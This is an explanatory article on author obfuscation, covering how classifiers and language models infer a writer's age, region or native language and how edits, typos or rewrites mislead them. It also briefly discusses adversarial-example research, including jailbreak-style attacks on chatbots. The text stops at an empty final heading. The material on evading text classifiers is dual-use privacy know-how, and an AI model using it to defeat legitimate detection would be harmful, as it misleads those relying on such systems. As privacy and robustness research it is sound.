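# Small edits or substantial rewrites: changing a text to mislead author profiling, and who notices

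## What does a profiler read in a text, and what counts as misleading it?

Author profiling infers a person's traits, such as age, gender, home region or occupation, from their writing. It interests police investigating an anonymous threat and companies that want to know what sort of people like a product. Profiling uses only the words, so a pseudonym or a hidden network address does not stop it. Someone who wants to keep these traits private has to change the text itself, with anything from two misspellings to a full rewrite. Research on such changes is called author obfuscation or adversarial stylometry (stylometry is the measurement of writing style). Below, "the writer" is the person whose text is profiled, and a "profiler" is any system that infers the writer's traits from the text.

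The invented post "Ugh, my mum's making me revise before footy on Saturday" doesn't mention the writer's age or country. Most British readers would still guess that a schoolchild in Britain wrote it, and a profiler can make the same guess.

Profiling is closely related to authorship attribution, which decides who in a closed list of candidates wrote a text, and authorship verification, which decides whether the same person wrote two texts. Both need known writing for comparison, usually several thousand words per candidate according to Wang (2023), *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*. Profiling needs no other writing by the same person. According to *Author Profiling 2017* (2017), the task page of PAN, a long-running competition series in text forensics, attribution and verification study an individual's language habits, while profiling studies those shared by a group. A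 profile can also help attribution by sharply shortening a list of suspects, and language models can now re-identify some pseudonymous users outright, as *AgentDoxx* (2026) recounts.

### Two kinds of profiler

The older kind is a trained classifier. Its builder collects texts by people of known age, say, turns each text into a list of counts, and runs a learning algorithm that finds a weight for every count. To decide between two groups, a linear classifier then computes

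score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where each x is how often some feature occurs in the new text, each w is the weight that training gave that feature, and b is a constant. A positive score means one group, a negative score the other. The text can change its label only by changing its counts.

The features may be whole words or character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. The three-character runs in "footy" are "foo", "oot" and "oty". *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) favours runs of two or three characters because longer ones pick up too much of the topic. It also notes that common runs far outnumber common words, so there are more of them to count. According to *Oldies but Goldies* (2025), such runs capture punctuation and capitalisation habits as well as vocabulary.

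A profiler's method can be simple. Wang simulated a company trying to identify an anonymous reviewer among 17 employees, with about 6,500 words of known writing from each. A standard classifier using only function words (small grammatical words such as "is" and "that") ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for blind guessing. This was authorship attribution, but the same method works for profiling if the classifier predicts age groups instead of names.

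*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) points out that classifiers are limited by their need for labelled examples. Someone has to gather texts by people with known traits, from the same kind of source, for every trait of interest. A large language model can be asked about a text directly, without those examples. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) works through a short post that complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", crowds before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The poster also remembers coming home from school to watch the opening of the 2010 Asian Games. The place names and customs point to Doha, and the school memory gives a current age of about 28 to 33. A word-counting classifier could learn that "karak" is a Gulf word, but it could not calculate the poster's age from the date of the Games.

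Language models are not uniformly better profilers. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) compared four of them with older classifiers at inferring people's occupations and interests from 50 tweets per person. Gemini did best throughout. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about as well on broad occupational groups but worse on finer ones.

### How often the guesses are right

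Measuring a profiler's accuracy requires texts whose authors' traits are known, and researchers can rarely publish those. The best-known early test of language models used 520 real Reddit profiles, which the researchers kept private (*SPARC*, 2026). Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a public substitute, SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). They had GPT-4 create 300 fictional people, each with a writing style and eight traits: age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. Language-model agents played these people in 103 Reddit-style threads, with instructions to stay in character without stating a trait outright. The team labelled the resulting 7,823 comments by hand, marking which traits a reader could infer and how hard each inference was on a scale of 1 to 5. Forty people who saw these comments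 mixed with real Reddit comments told them apart correctly 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

On SynthPAI, GPT-4 got 76% of the traits right in 2024. In September 2026, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported 88.7% for GPT-4o reading a person's whole comment history in a single pass. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which accepts an age range that contains the true age, or the right wider region in place of the right town. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current ones may well do better. The same single-pass method was also right 94.8% of the time on real Reddit users whose age and sex were taken from their own profile tags, counting only the 143 users for whom every method compared returned an answer.

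Profiling an author from a single post is much harder. In a side test, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) asked three language models to infer authors' traits from the text of one post at a time. The 10,000 Twitter/X posts came from 1,000 people who had reported their traits in a survey. Two of the models mostly declined to answer. The third, Claude, got gender right 69% of the time, where always naming the more common gender would score 54%, and political ideology 35% of the time against 31%. For the other traits it did no better than always naming the largest group. It got race right 79% of the time, but 79% of the panel was White, and it recognised 17% of the Black authors.

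These results are compatible because the texts differ in how many clues they contain. A SynthPAI profile holds about 26 comments on average, written by agents meant to sound like their characters, while an ordinary tweet may contain no clue. The invented post about revision is a single text, like the tweets, but unusually full of clues.

### Style clues and content clues

In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues sort the evidence into two types, and this distinction matters for nearly every question about altering a text.

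Style clues come from how a text is written, including its spelling, punctuation, function words, and the length and rhythm of its sentences. In an example that Wang borrows, "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "No one fitting could be found to tend her needs" report the same fact, but a writer who habitually prefers one pattern gives a profiler a clue. Groups have such habits too. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* cites a study of over 71,000 blogs in which older bloggers used pronouns less often and prepositions and determiners (words like "the" and "this") more often.

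Content clues are things the writer mentions, such as a dish, a landmark or a school term. Staab and colleagues describe a commenter who walked over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the commenter was there at the time. Software that blanks out place names would find nothing to remove. In another of their examples, the writer was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. Deleting either detail would not hide the writer's age, because the other also reveals it.

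*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained small models on each author's content words alone and on function words alone, and for most of the eight authors either kind was enough to tell that author's texts from the others'. Content clues tend to be concentrated in a few posts. In the real Reddit histories, the posts that Khan and colleagues' system cited as evidence made up a median of about 3% of what a person had written. Those posts alone gave the right answer 51.9% of the time, against 7.5% for the same number of posts picked at random.

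A single word can be both a style clue and a content clue. In the invented post, "revise" is a style clue because an American would more likely write "study", and a content clue because people who revise mostly have exams coming. The spelling "mum" suggests Britain or another Commonwealth country, and a mother who can *make* the writer do something suggests a teenager living at home. "Footy" is vaguer, because Australians also use it, for a different game. Replacing "revise" with "study" removes the British usage, but the post still mentions schoolwork.

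### What counts as misleading

Wang defines the aim for authorship attribution, and the same definition applies to profiling. If f is the profiler, x the original text and y the author's true trait, an altered text x′ misleads the profiler when f(x′) ≠ y. The writer may accept any wrong answer or want a particular one, such as appearing to be 40. Wang calls the second kind targeted.

One wrong answer proves little, though, because profilers also misjudge unaltered texts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents six leading language models misjudging authors' ages from unaltered texts that run against stereotype. Protection therefore has to be measured as the profiler's success rate on original texts minus its rate on altered ones. The natural floor is the rate a profiler would reach by ignoring the text and always naming the most common group. For gender in the single-post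 test, the success rate on original texts is only 15 points above that floor.

A text of random words would bring any profiler down to that floor, and would be useless to the writer. Author-obfuscation research accordingly makes three demands, which Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Being Average*, set out from the PAN competition of 2016:

- Safety: analysis of the altered text should not reveal its author. For profiling, it should not reveal the author's traits, and the measure of success is protection.
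- Soundness: the altered text should mean the same as the original.
- Sensibleness ("sensibility" in their paper): the text should not arouse suspicion that anyone has tampered with it. This is the question of detectability, and the answer depends on who is looking: a reader who has only the altered text, a reader who can compare it with the original, or a piece of software.

Karadzhov and colleagues call these objectives conflicting, and the 2016 results support this. The organisers measured safety by running 44 verification programs on the altered texts, and had people judge soundness and sensibleness. Karadzhov's team produced the safest texts, lowering the programs' average performance by 0.10 to 0.16 depending on the test set, but their output read badly. Another system, which only substituted occasional words, scored high on soundness and sensibleness but lowered performance by no more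 than 0.05.

Soundness is harder to achieve in profiling than in attribution. A writer can drop a revealing turn of phrase and keep the meaning, but if the clue is a mention of a mother, an exam or a football match, removing it also removes some of what the writer wanted to tell people.

### Measuring the size of a change

Here is the invented post again, with three alterations, also invented.

| Version | Text | Character edits | Words changed |
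|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ugh, my mum's making me revise before footy on Saturday | – | – |
| Two typos | Ugh, my mum's making me revse before foty on Saturday | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| One word swapped | Ugh, my mum's making me study before footy on Saturday | 6 | 1 of 10 |
| Full rewrite | I have some work to finish before I can enjoy the weekend | about 40 | 9 of 10 |

The first measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Each typo here is one deletion, while changing "revise" to "study" takes five replacements and a deletion. The share of words changed is a simpler measure, and it can rank the same edits differently, since the typos change fewer characters than the swap but more words. A claim that a method makes "small" changes therefore means little unless the unit is given.

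Neither count reflects meaning, which embedding similarity is meant to capture. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts u and v is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. BERTScore, a closely related measure, compares the texts token by token (tokens are words or pieces of words). In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked people to rewrite posts so that a model could no longer infer a trait, and used BERTScore partly to catch anyone who submitted unrelated text.

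These scores depend on the model behind them, so a 0.9 in one study may not match a 0.9 in another. Khan and colleagues treat embedding similarity as only a "coarse semantic proxy". All the measures also count changing a clue the same as changing a word that reveals nothing, which matters more for privacy. Turning "Saturday" into "Sunday" takes three character edits and changes one word in ten, the same share as turning "revise" into "study", but it hides nothing about the writer's age or country.

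## Why is an adversarial example usually defined by a small change?

Research on misleading classifiers pays close attention to the size of a change because the field took off after a discovery about tiny changes to images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image-recognition network label it wrongly. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the team had expected to need obvious changes to the background or the object itself. The changes they found were almost invisible to people, and they named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

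Their search tried to solve this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and r lists the change to each pixel. f is the network, and l is the wrong label the researchers want it to give. ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary geometric length of r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range.

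For every network and picture they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original. In a set of 64 photographs, the average distortion per pixel was about 0.0065, under 1% of a pixel's range. Random noise about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial changes made handwritten digits hardly readable to people, yet about half of them still got the right label, while none of the adversarial versions did.

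Later work turned the problem round. Researchers fixed a limit on size and looked for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here δ (delta) is the change, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size, and p selects how it is measured. With p = 2 it is the geometric length, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel. With p = 0 it is the number of pixels that differ, which is the closest of the three to counting changed words. A common limit for photographs is 8/255 with p = ∞, so no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers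 on defences that used rules of this kind.

Not all definitions of "adversarial example" require a small change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" (changes to the input). Goodfellow and others later gave a broader definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017): any input that someone deliberately crafts so that a model will get it wrong. This definition doesn't limit the size of the change or require an original input. Rewriting a whole post to mislead a profiler therefore produces an adversarial example by the second definition but not the first. The narrower definition is still common. For example, the theory paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as the result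 of a small perturbation of a real example.

### What a small change secures

The change is kept small mainly so that the correct answer stays the same. Researchers can count a classifier's answer as an error only if they know the right one, and altering a picture could change it. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a small perturbation cannot change the category of object in a picture, so every picture close enough to a picture of a cat also shows a cat. Researchers can therefore give thousands of altered pictures the labels of their originals without anyone looking at them, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation. Without some such rule, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog and count the answer "dog" as a success.

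A small change also makes clear that the model is at fault. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* acknowledges that a wrong output would be unremarkable if the altered input did not resemble the original. The 2013 result was surprising because the network gave different answers for two pictures that looked identical to people.

A shared limit also makes results comparable. If two attacks stay within 8/255, the one that causes more errors is stronger. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, recall that the norm limit in the 2014 paper was meant as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions were not carrying over.

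Author profiling doesn't need a small change to keep the correct answer fixed, because the label describes the writer. A sixteen-year-old is still sixteen after swapping one word of a post, rewriting it from scratch or replacing it with unrelated text. The test f(x′) ≠ y therefore stays valid however far x′ is from x. Some labels do change with the text, such as SynthPAI's marks for inferable traits, but those record how much a text reveals about its writer, which a rewrite is meant to reduce.

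It also matters less to the writer whether an error comes from a defect in the profiler. If a rewrite removes every clue, the profiler can only guess, and a wrong guess reveals no defect because a human reader would do no better. Someone studying the profiler's weaknesses would learn little from such a rewrite, but it is the best result available to the writer, because even a much better profiler could not use the missing clues.

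The remaining reasons to limit the changes are soundness and sensibleness, which are already requirements of author obfuscation alongside safety, and the writer's wish to keep sounding like the same person. None of these depends only on how much of the text changes. In the invented post about revision, changing "Saturday" to "Sunday" makes the message false, while a careful paraphrase could change most of the words and keep it true.

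### From pixels to words

An invisible change has no clear counterpart in text, because a letter can't be altered by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can, and anyone who has both versions of a sentence can find the edit. Researchers commonly kept the form of the image definition but replaced the norm with another measure of distance. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) writes the condition as G(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where x̃ is the altered text and G is a "proxy distance measure" that stands in for what a person would notice.

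Which changes count as small depends on what "unnoticed" means. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates attacks that aim at visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks almost the same (misspelling "footy" as "foty"), from those that aim at semantic imperceptibility, where it means almost the same (replacing "revise" with "study"). *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, doubts visual imperceptibility because people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax.

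Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tried to bring order to this. They defined a successful adversarial text as one that misleads the model and also satisfies a set of constraints, which they sorted into four kinds:

- Semantics: the same demand as soundness. "Sunday" for "Saturday" breaks this.
- Grammaticality: the alteration adds no errors, as "my mum's making me revises" would.
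- Overlap: the two texts share enough of their characters, by edit distance or a similar count. A full rewrite breaks this constraint almost by definition.
- Non-suspicion: the same demand as sensibleness. Their example is a Shakespeare sonnet with "Shall I" changed to "Am I gonna", which keeps the sense but brings in a word that Shakespeare never used.

Overlap is the only constraint that limits the size of a change, and Morris and colleagues accept that different uses call for different constraints. A writer hiding from a profiler can do without the overlap constraint, but nearly every such writer cares about preserving the text's meaning. Grammatical errors matter mostly when they raise suspicion, and a teenager's post can contain many without surprising anyone.

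For most tasks, an edit that preserves a text's meaning also preserves its correct label. Morris and colleagues give an exception, the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, in which changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. In author profiling, a writer can change the meaning entirely without changing the correct label, because the label describes the writer.

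Morris and colleagues then checked whether two published methods, TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack, kept to the constraints. Both methods swap words for near-synonyms until a classifier errs, and they were tested on classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues wanted. An automatic grammar checker found that 38% of the changes added errors, including some that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When judges saw a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences, they told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

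In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and its "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output went from positive to negative. A reader might well have judged the edited review negative too, in which case the classifier made no mistake. The norm limit had solved this problem for images.

Morris and colleagues next reran TextFooler's search with higher minimum similarity for each swapped word and for the whole sentence, plus the grammar checker. Meaning ratings rose to about 4, and judges' accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. The success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film-review sentences, and by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets. The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the loss. Without it, success on the film sentences was 52.9%.

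That result probably carries over only partly to profiling. In a review, the words that reveal the verdict also state it, so a method that must keep the meaning can change little. Much the same is true of content clues in profiling, but a near-synonym can often replace a style clue with little loss of meaning.

### What attackers need

Security researchers complained, more basically, that hardly any real attacker needs an invisible change. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five settings by what they are free to submit, and all but the first have a counterpart in profiling.

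| Setting | What the attacker may submit | Nearest case in profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None, since any edit to a text is visible beside the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A writer with a message to post, who needs it to say the same thing |
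| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for real | A writer who poses as someone else and may say whatever suits the pose |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | A writer who needs one question answered and can drop the rest |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A writer who fills an account with throwaway text to spoil its profile |

Most writers who want to stay private belong in the second row. They didn't choose their message for its safety, and they can change the text as much as they like as long as it keeps that message. Many also need the result to look like an ordinary post, which is the third row's condition.

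Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker could only make changes that people can't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past copyright software can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result. Papers on self-driving cars discussed the danger of subtle changes to stop signs, but Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Being less noticeable often helps an attacker, for example by giving them deniability or more time before anyone reacts, but they can give up some of that benefit for other advantages.

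Their remark on disguises applies to profiling. If an attacker puts on a mask before reaching the camera, the difference between the mask and the bare face doesn't affect security, because the guards never saw the bare face. Similarly, the profiler and the forum's readers usually don't have the writer's first draft, so they can judge only whether the posted text looks odd. The size of the change matters when someone has the original, for instance because the writer edited a post that was already public.

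A defence that resists small changes may also fail against large ones. For handwritten digits, the best defence in 2018 had withstood many attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.3. It failed every time when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background of the images as much as they liked but left the digits readable. A second attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of 6 tries to succeed. Similarly, a profiler that copes well with typos may not cope with a rewrite.

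They also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an ordinary, unchanged input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Its counterpart in profiling is a writer who posts an unaltered text and is misjudged anyway.

In the same paper, co-author Goodfellow expresses a reservation. He considers research on small-norm changes useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks work or fail, even without a realistic attacker, and thinks it may help security later.

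Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that researchers use adversarial texts for several purposes and mix up their requirements. Small changes make sense when the altered texts will serve as extra training data, which needs to be of good quality. Someone sending abuse past a filter wants the recipient to understand it, but doesn't care whether they notice the changed spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked the attacker's goals, putting misleading the classifier, preserving the meaning and keeping the effort low above making few changes and producing fluent text. They still valued quality, because spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, but would give it up first when the goals conflict.

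Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replied that in many situations an attack also has to get past a human reader. A fake review has to fool a classifier and then persuade shoppers, who will ignore it if it looks machine-written. Tonni and colleagues agree that invisibility is the wrong standard for text and propose measuring how suspicious a text looks instead. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), who tested altered texts on readers, take a similar position in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*

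The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each has a different audience in mind, and in profiling the audience varies from one writer to the next. If only a marketing company's software is likely to analyze the text closely, Chen and colleagues' ranking fits and an odd phrase does no harm. On a support forum where the writer hopes for sympathetic answers from people, odd phrasing is a serious drawback. The number of edits does not matter for its own sake in either case.

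### How far past the boundary

There is also a technical argument against the smallest possible change, and it concerns how the alteration fares against a profiler that the writer has never seen. Biggio and Roli trace research on misleading classifiers back to 2004, nearly a decade before Szegedy's pictures, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. To them the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed is the main misconception about such attacks. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how sensitive networks are, and for that question the smallest change is the right thing to look for. Testing whether a system is secure calls for something else. Biggio and Roli set two problems side by side:

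minimum distance: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

maximum confidence: maximise [the highest f_l(x′) among the wrong classes l] − f_k(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here d is any measure of distance, f_k(x′) is the classifier's confidence that the altered input belongs to its true class k, and d_max is the most change the attacker will accept. In the first problem, the attacker stops as soon as the label flips. In the second, the attacker uses the whole allowance to make f_k(x′) as low as possible.

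A linear profiler with invented weights illustrates the difference. A positive score means a teenager and a negative score means an adult. "Revise" has weight 0.9, "mum" 0.8 and "footy" 0.5, all other words have weight zero, and the constant is −0.6. The invented post scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.6, so the profiler labels the writer a teenager. Replacing any one of the three words with a neutral one leaves the score above zero. Replacing both "revise" and "mum" lowers it to −0.1, so the minimum distance is two words.

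Now suppose the real profiler learned from other texts and gives "footy" a weight of 0.7. The altered post scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the profiler again labels the writer a teenager. A writer who allows three changes and makes all three scores −0.6 on both profilers.

The writer in the example needs that margin because they cannot access the real profiler. Chen and colleagues criticise attack research for assuming that attackers can see a classifier's confidence scores, when in practice they usually learn only whether a message got through. Someone worried about profiling typically learns even less, and may never find out whether anybody profiled them. They have to guess which alteration will work, at best by tuning it on a substitute model. Success therefore depends on transfer, the extent to which an alteration that misleads one profiler also misleads another.

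Szegedy and colleagues tested on digits whether changes made to fool one network also fool another. Changes just large enough to defeat one network completely caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another, depending on the pair. According to Biggio and Roli, high-confidence changes transfer better, and later researchers used them to break several defences that had seemed to work against minimal changes. Biggio and Roli recommend reporting a "security evaluation curve", which plots a classifier's accuracy against the amount of change allowed. For a profiler, the curve would show how much protection each further edit adds, so the size of the change would be measured without setting a fixed limit on it.

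### After language models

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that now mostly studies large language models and has mostly stopped limiting the size of changes. The paper attributes this to a difference in what counts as an error. With images, that depended on the input, since a classifier is right to answer "dog" if an attacker has turned a picture of a cat into one of a dog. The norm limit therefore served as a proxy for "still the same picture". Much current work concerns prompts that make a chatbot produce harmful content, which is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers let attackers write anything.

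Rando and colleagues think dropping the norm limit makes research more realistic but progress harder to measure. Under the old rules, everyone agreed on what an attack could do and what counted as success, yet robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. With no limits, and with success depending on a judgement about whether an answer is harmful, they doubt that anybody can tell whether defences are improving. They want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real danger, in which case a loosely defined problem is acceptable, or to advance scientific understanding, in which case they favour narrow, formal problems such as norm-bounded ones. They also present the opposing view that researchers always knew the norm limit was a simplification and have dropped it to address real security problems at last.

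Profiling has features of both eras. As with harmful answers, the standard for an error does not depend on the input. If the writer is sixteen, sixteen is the right answer whatever the post says, so the task itself does not limit the size of the change. But success is as easy to count as it was for images, because the writer's age is a fact and the profiler either names it or doesn't. The difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe arises instead in measuring how much an alteration damages the post. A study of rewriting has to establish whether the post still means the same, still sounds like its author and still passes for untouched, which requires either human judges or a proxy that someone has checked against them.

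## Why do typos protect less than changed words?

Replacing a word takes only a few more keystrokes than adding a typo, but it can affect a profiler much more. At best, a typo stops the profiler from using the original word as a clue. A replacement can also give the profiler evidence for a wrong answer.

### What each edit does to the score

Logistic regression, a common kind of linear classifier, shows the difference most clearly. Its score is the usual weighted sum of word counts, and it has a direct meaning as log-odds. If the profiler puts the probability that the writer is a teenager at p, then

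score = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means 50%.

Suppose a person's recent posts score 4.0, which means a 98% probability that the writer is a teenager. Five words contribute 2.9 of that score: "revise" (0.9), "mum" (0.8), "footy" (0.5), "mocks" (British practice exams, 0.4) and "lol" (0.3). The other 1.1 comes from dozens of ordinary words that teenagers use slightly more often than adults. These weights are invented.

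| Version | Five clue words | All other words | Score | Probability of a teenager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2.9 | +1.1 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Five typos | 0 | +1.1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Five substitutes | −1.5 | +1.1 | −0.4 | 40% |

If the writer misspells the five words, a profiler that counts whole words gives them no weight, because those spellings weren't in its training data. The score falls by 2.9 to 1.1, which still gives the original label a 75% probability. If the writer instead replaces them with words that adults use more often, worth −0.3 each, the score falls by another 1.5 to −0.4, and the label changes.

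More typos wouldn't help much. If the remaining 1.1 comes from 40 words, each contributes less than 0.03 on average, and misspelling 20 of them as well would still leave about 0.55, or 63%. Typos alone change the label only when the remaining words already favour the other label. That can happen in a short text with one or two strong clues, but a long posting history usually contains too much other evidence.

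### Many profilers can still read the word

This arithmetic overstates how much typos protect, because it assumes that a misspelt word loses all its weight. This is true only of profilers that match whole words. A profiler that counts character n-grams keeps part of the evidence. "Football" contains six three-character runs, and the misspelling "footbal" still has five of them. Swapping letters in the middle of a word removes more runs, so "certianly" keeps only three of the seven in "certainly". Short words lose the most, and "revse" keeps one of the four runs in "revise".

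Software can also correct the typo before the profiler counts anything. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this for misspellings people type on purpose. It keeps the first letters of a word and turns the rest into a code for its sound. Then it looks up English words that have the same code and are only a few character edits away. If several match, BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, picks the one that best fits the sentence. Codes of this kind ignore vowels after the opening letters, so "revse" matches "revise" and "foty" matches "footy". The tool would probably correct both typos in the invented post.

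Large language models can recover a misspelled word without a separate corrector. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three Llama models sentences with the inner letters of one long word scrambled, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship". At each layer, they compared the model's vector for the scrambled word with its vector for the correct one. The two had nothing in common at the start. By the last layer, they were almost the same if only a quarter of the inner letters had moved, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 if all of them had. In the largest model, the similarity for fully scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Blanking out the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models were working mainly from the letters. Ordinary typos are at the mild end of this range.

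People who build profilers can also train them on damaged text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) trained one version of BERT on text with the inner letters of words rearranged, and it performed almost as well as a version trained on clean text. Rearranging can make two words identical, such as "form" and "from", but this was fairly rare in the British National Corpus, and the intended word was often clear from context.

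Typos do make language models somewhat less accurate. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added realistic keyboard slips to test questions in 12 languages and gave them to 18 open models, all small by current standards. At a typo rate of 10% of the words, the Qwen models' scores on a reading-comprehension test fell from just over 50 to around 45, but they judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as before. Mathematics scores fell most, with Qwen's accuracy dropping from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

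Recognising a teenager's vocabulary is probably similar to the tasks that typos barely affect. Working out someone's age from the date of a sports event takes several steps of reasoning, so typos might interfere with it more. But a writer would need a lot of typos, and the larger models that a profiler would use today are probably less affected by them than the models in this study.

### Errors are a small part of the evidence

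The most direct recent evidence on language-model profilers comes from an experiment that removed errors from texts instead of adding them. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to identify the native languages of English learners from their essays. The 450 essays, 50 from each of nine language groups, averaged 193 words. The researchers first masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words so that the model couldn't simply take the answer from them.

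GPT-4o was right about 88.9% of the unedited essays, where guessing among nine languages would give about 11%. Human experts then corrected only the spelling and grammar. They made about 13 word edits per 100 words, and accuracy fell only to 85.1%. With an automatic corrector following the same rule, accuracy was 84.2%.

Removing every mistake lowered the profiler's accuracy by only four or five percentage points, although mistakes are the most obvious sign of a learner. In one essay, a Hindi speaker kept introducing statements with "As we know" and used phrases such as "to live well in this world", which are not errors. GPT-4o still answered Hindi after the corrections. Heavier editing lowered accuracy much more, to 64.9% when a language model corrected the grammar with no limit on its edits and to 28.7% when it paraphrased the whole essay. The accuracy of a second profiler, Qwen3.6-Plus,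 fell from 75.6% on the originals to 25.3% on the paraphrases.

This shows that for a language model, as for the linear profiler, the evidence is spread over far more words than the conspicuous ones, so a writer who scatters typos through a text leaves nearly all of it in place. However, this was not a test of added typos, and native language is only one trait.

Typos may also give a profiler more evidence. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023) shows GPT-4 citing misspellings to support its guesses. It took "prooven" as a sign of a German speaker, because German doubles vowels to change their sound, and "medecin" as a sign of an Arabic speaker. These explanations are not reliable. In the German example, GPT-4 also listed the correctly spelt words "interest" and "horizon" as misspellings. Even so, a random typo could lead a profiler of this kind to infer that the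 writer is not a native English speaker.

Spelling affects guesses about age too. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) showed 217 British-born people pairs of tweets that differed only in how one word was spelt (*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*). On average, participants guessed that the writer was 33.3 years old when the spelling was conventional and 22.4 when it wasn't. These averages combine deliberate spellings such as "2morrow" and "cooool" with slips such as "certianly" and "shpuld", so they don't show how much younger a plain typo makes someone seem. The study also measured perceived age, not true age, and pointed participants to the altered word.

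Language models made similar judgements to people. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both versions of a tweet, their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.85 and 0.83. The correlations were lower, at 0.52 and 0.41, for how much the change of spelling shifted a rating.

A teenager who adds typos to hide their age may therefore make it easier to detect. If the profiler in the invented example had learned to add 0.2 to the "teenager" score for every misspelling, the text with five typos would score 2.1, which gives an 89% probability that the writer is a teenager. The same typos might help an adult who wants to pass for someone younger.

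### Typos against substitutes on Twitter

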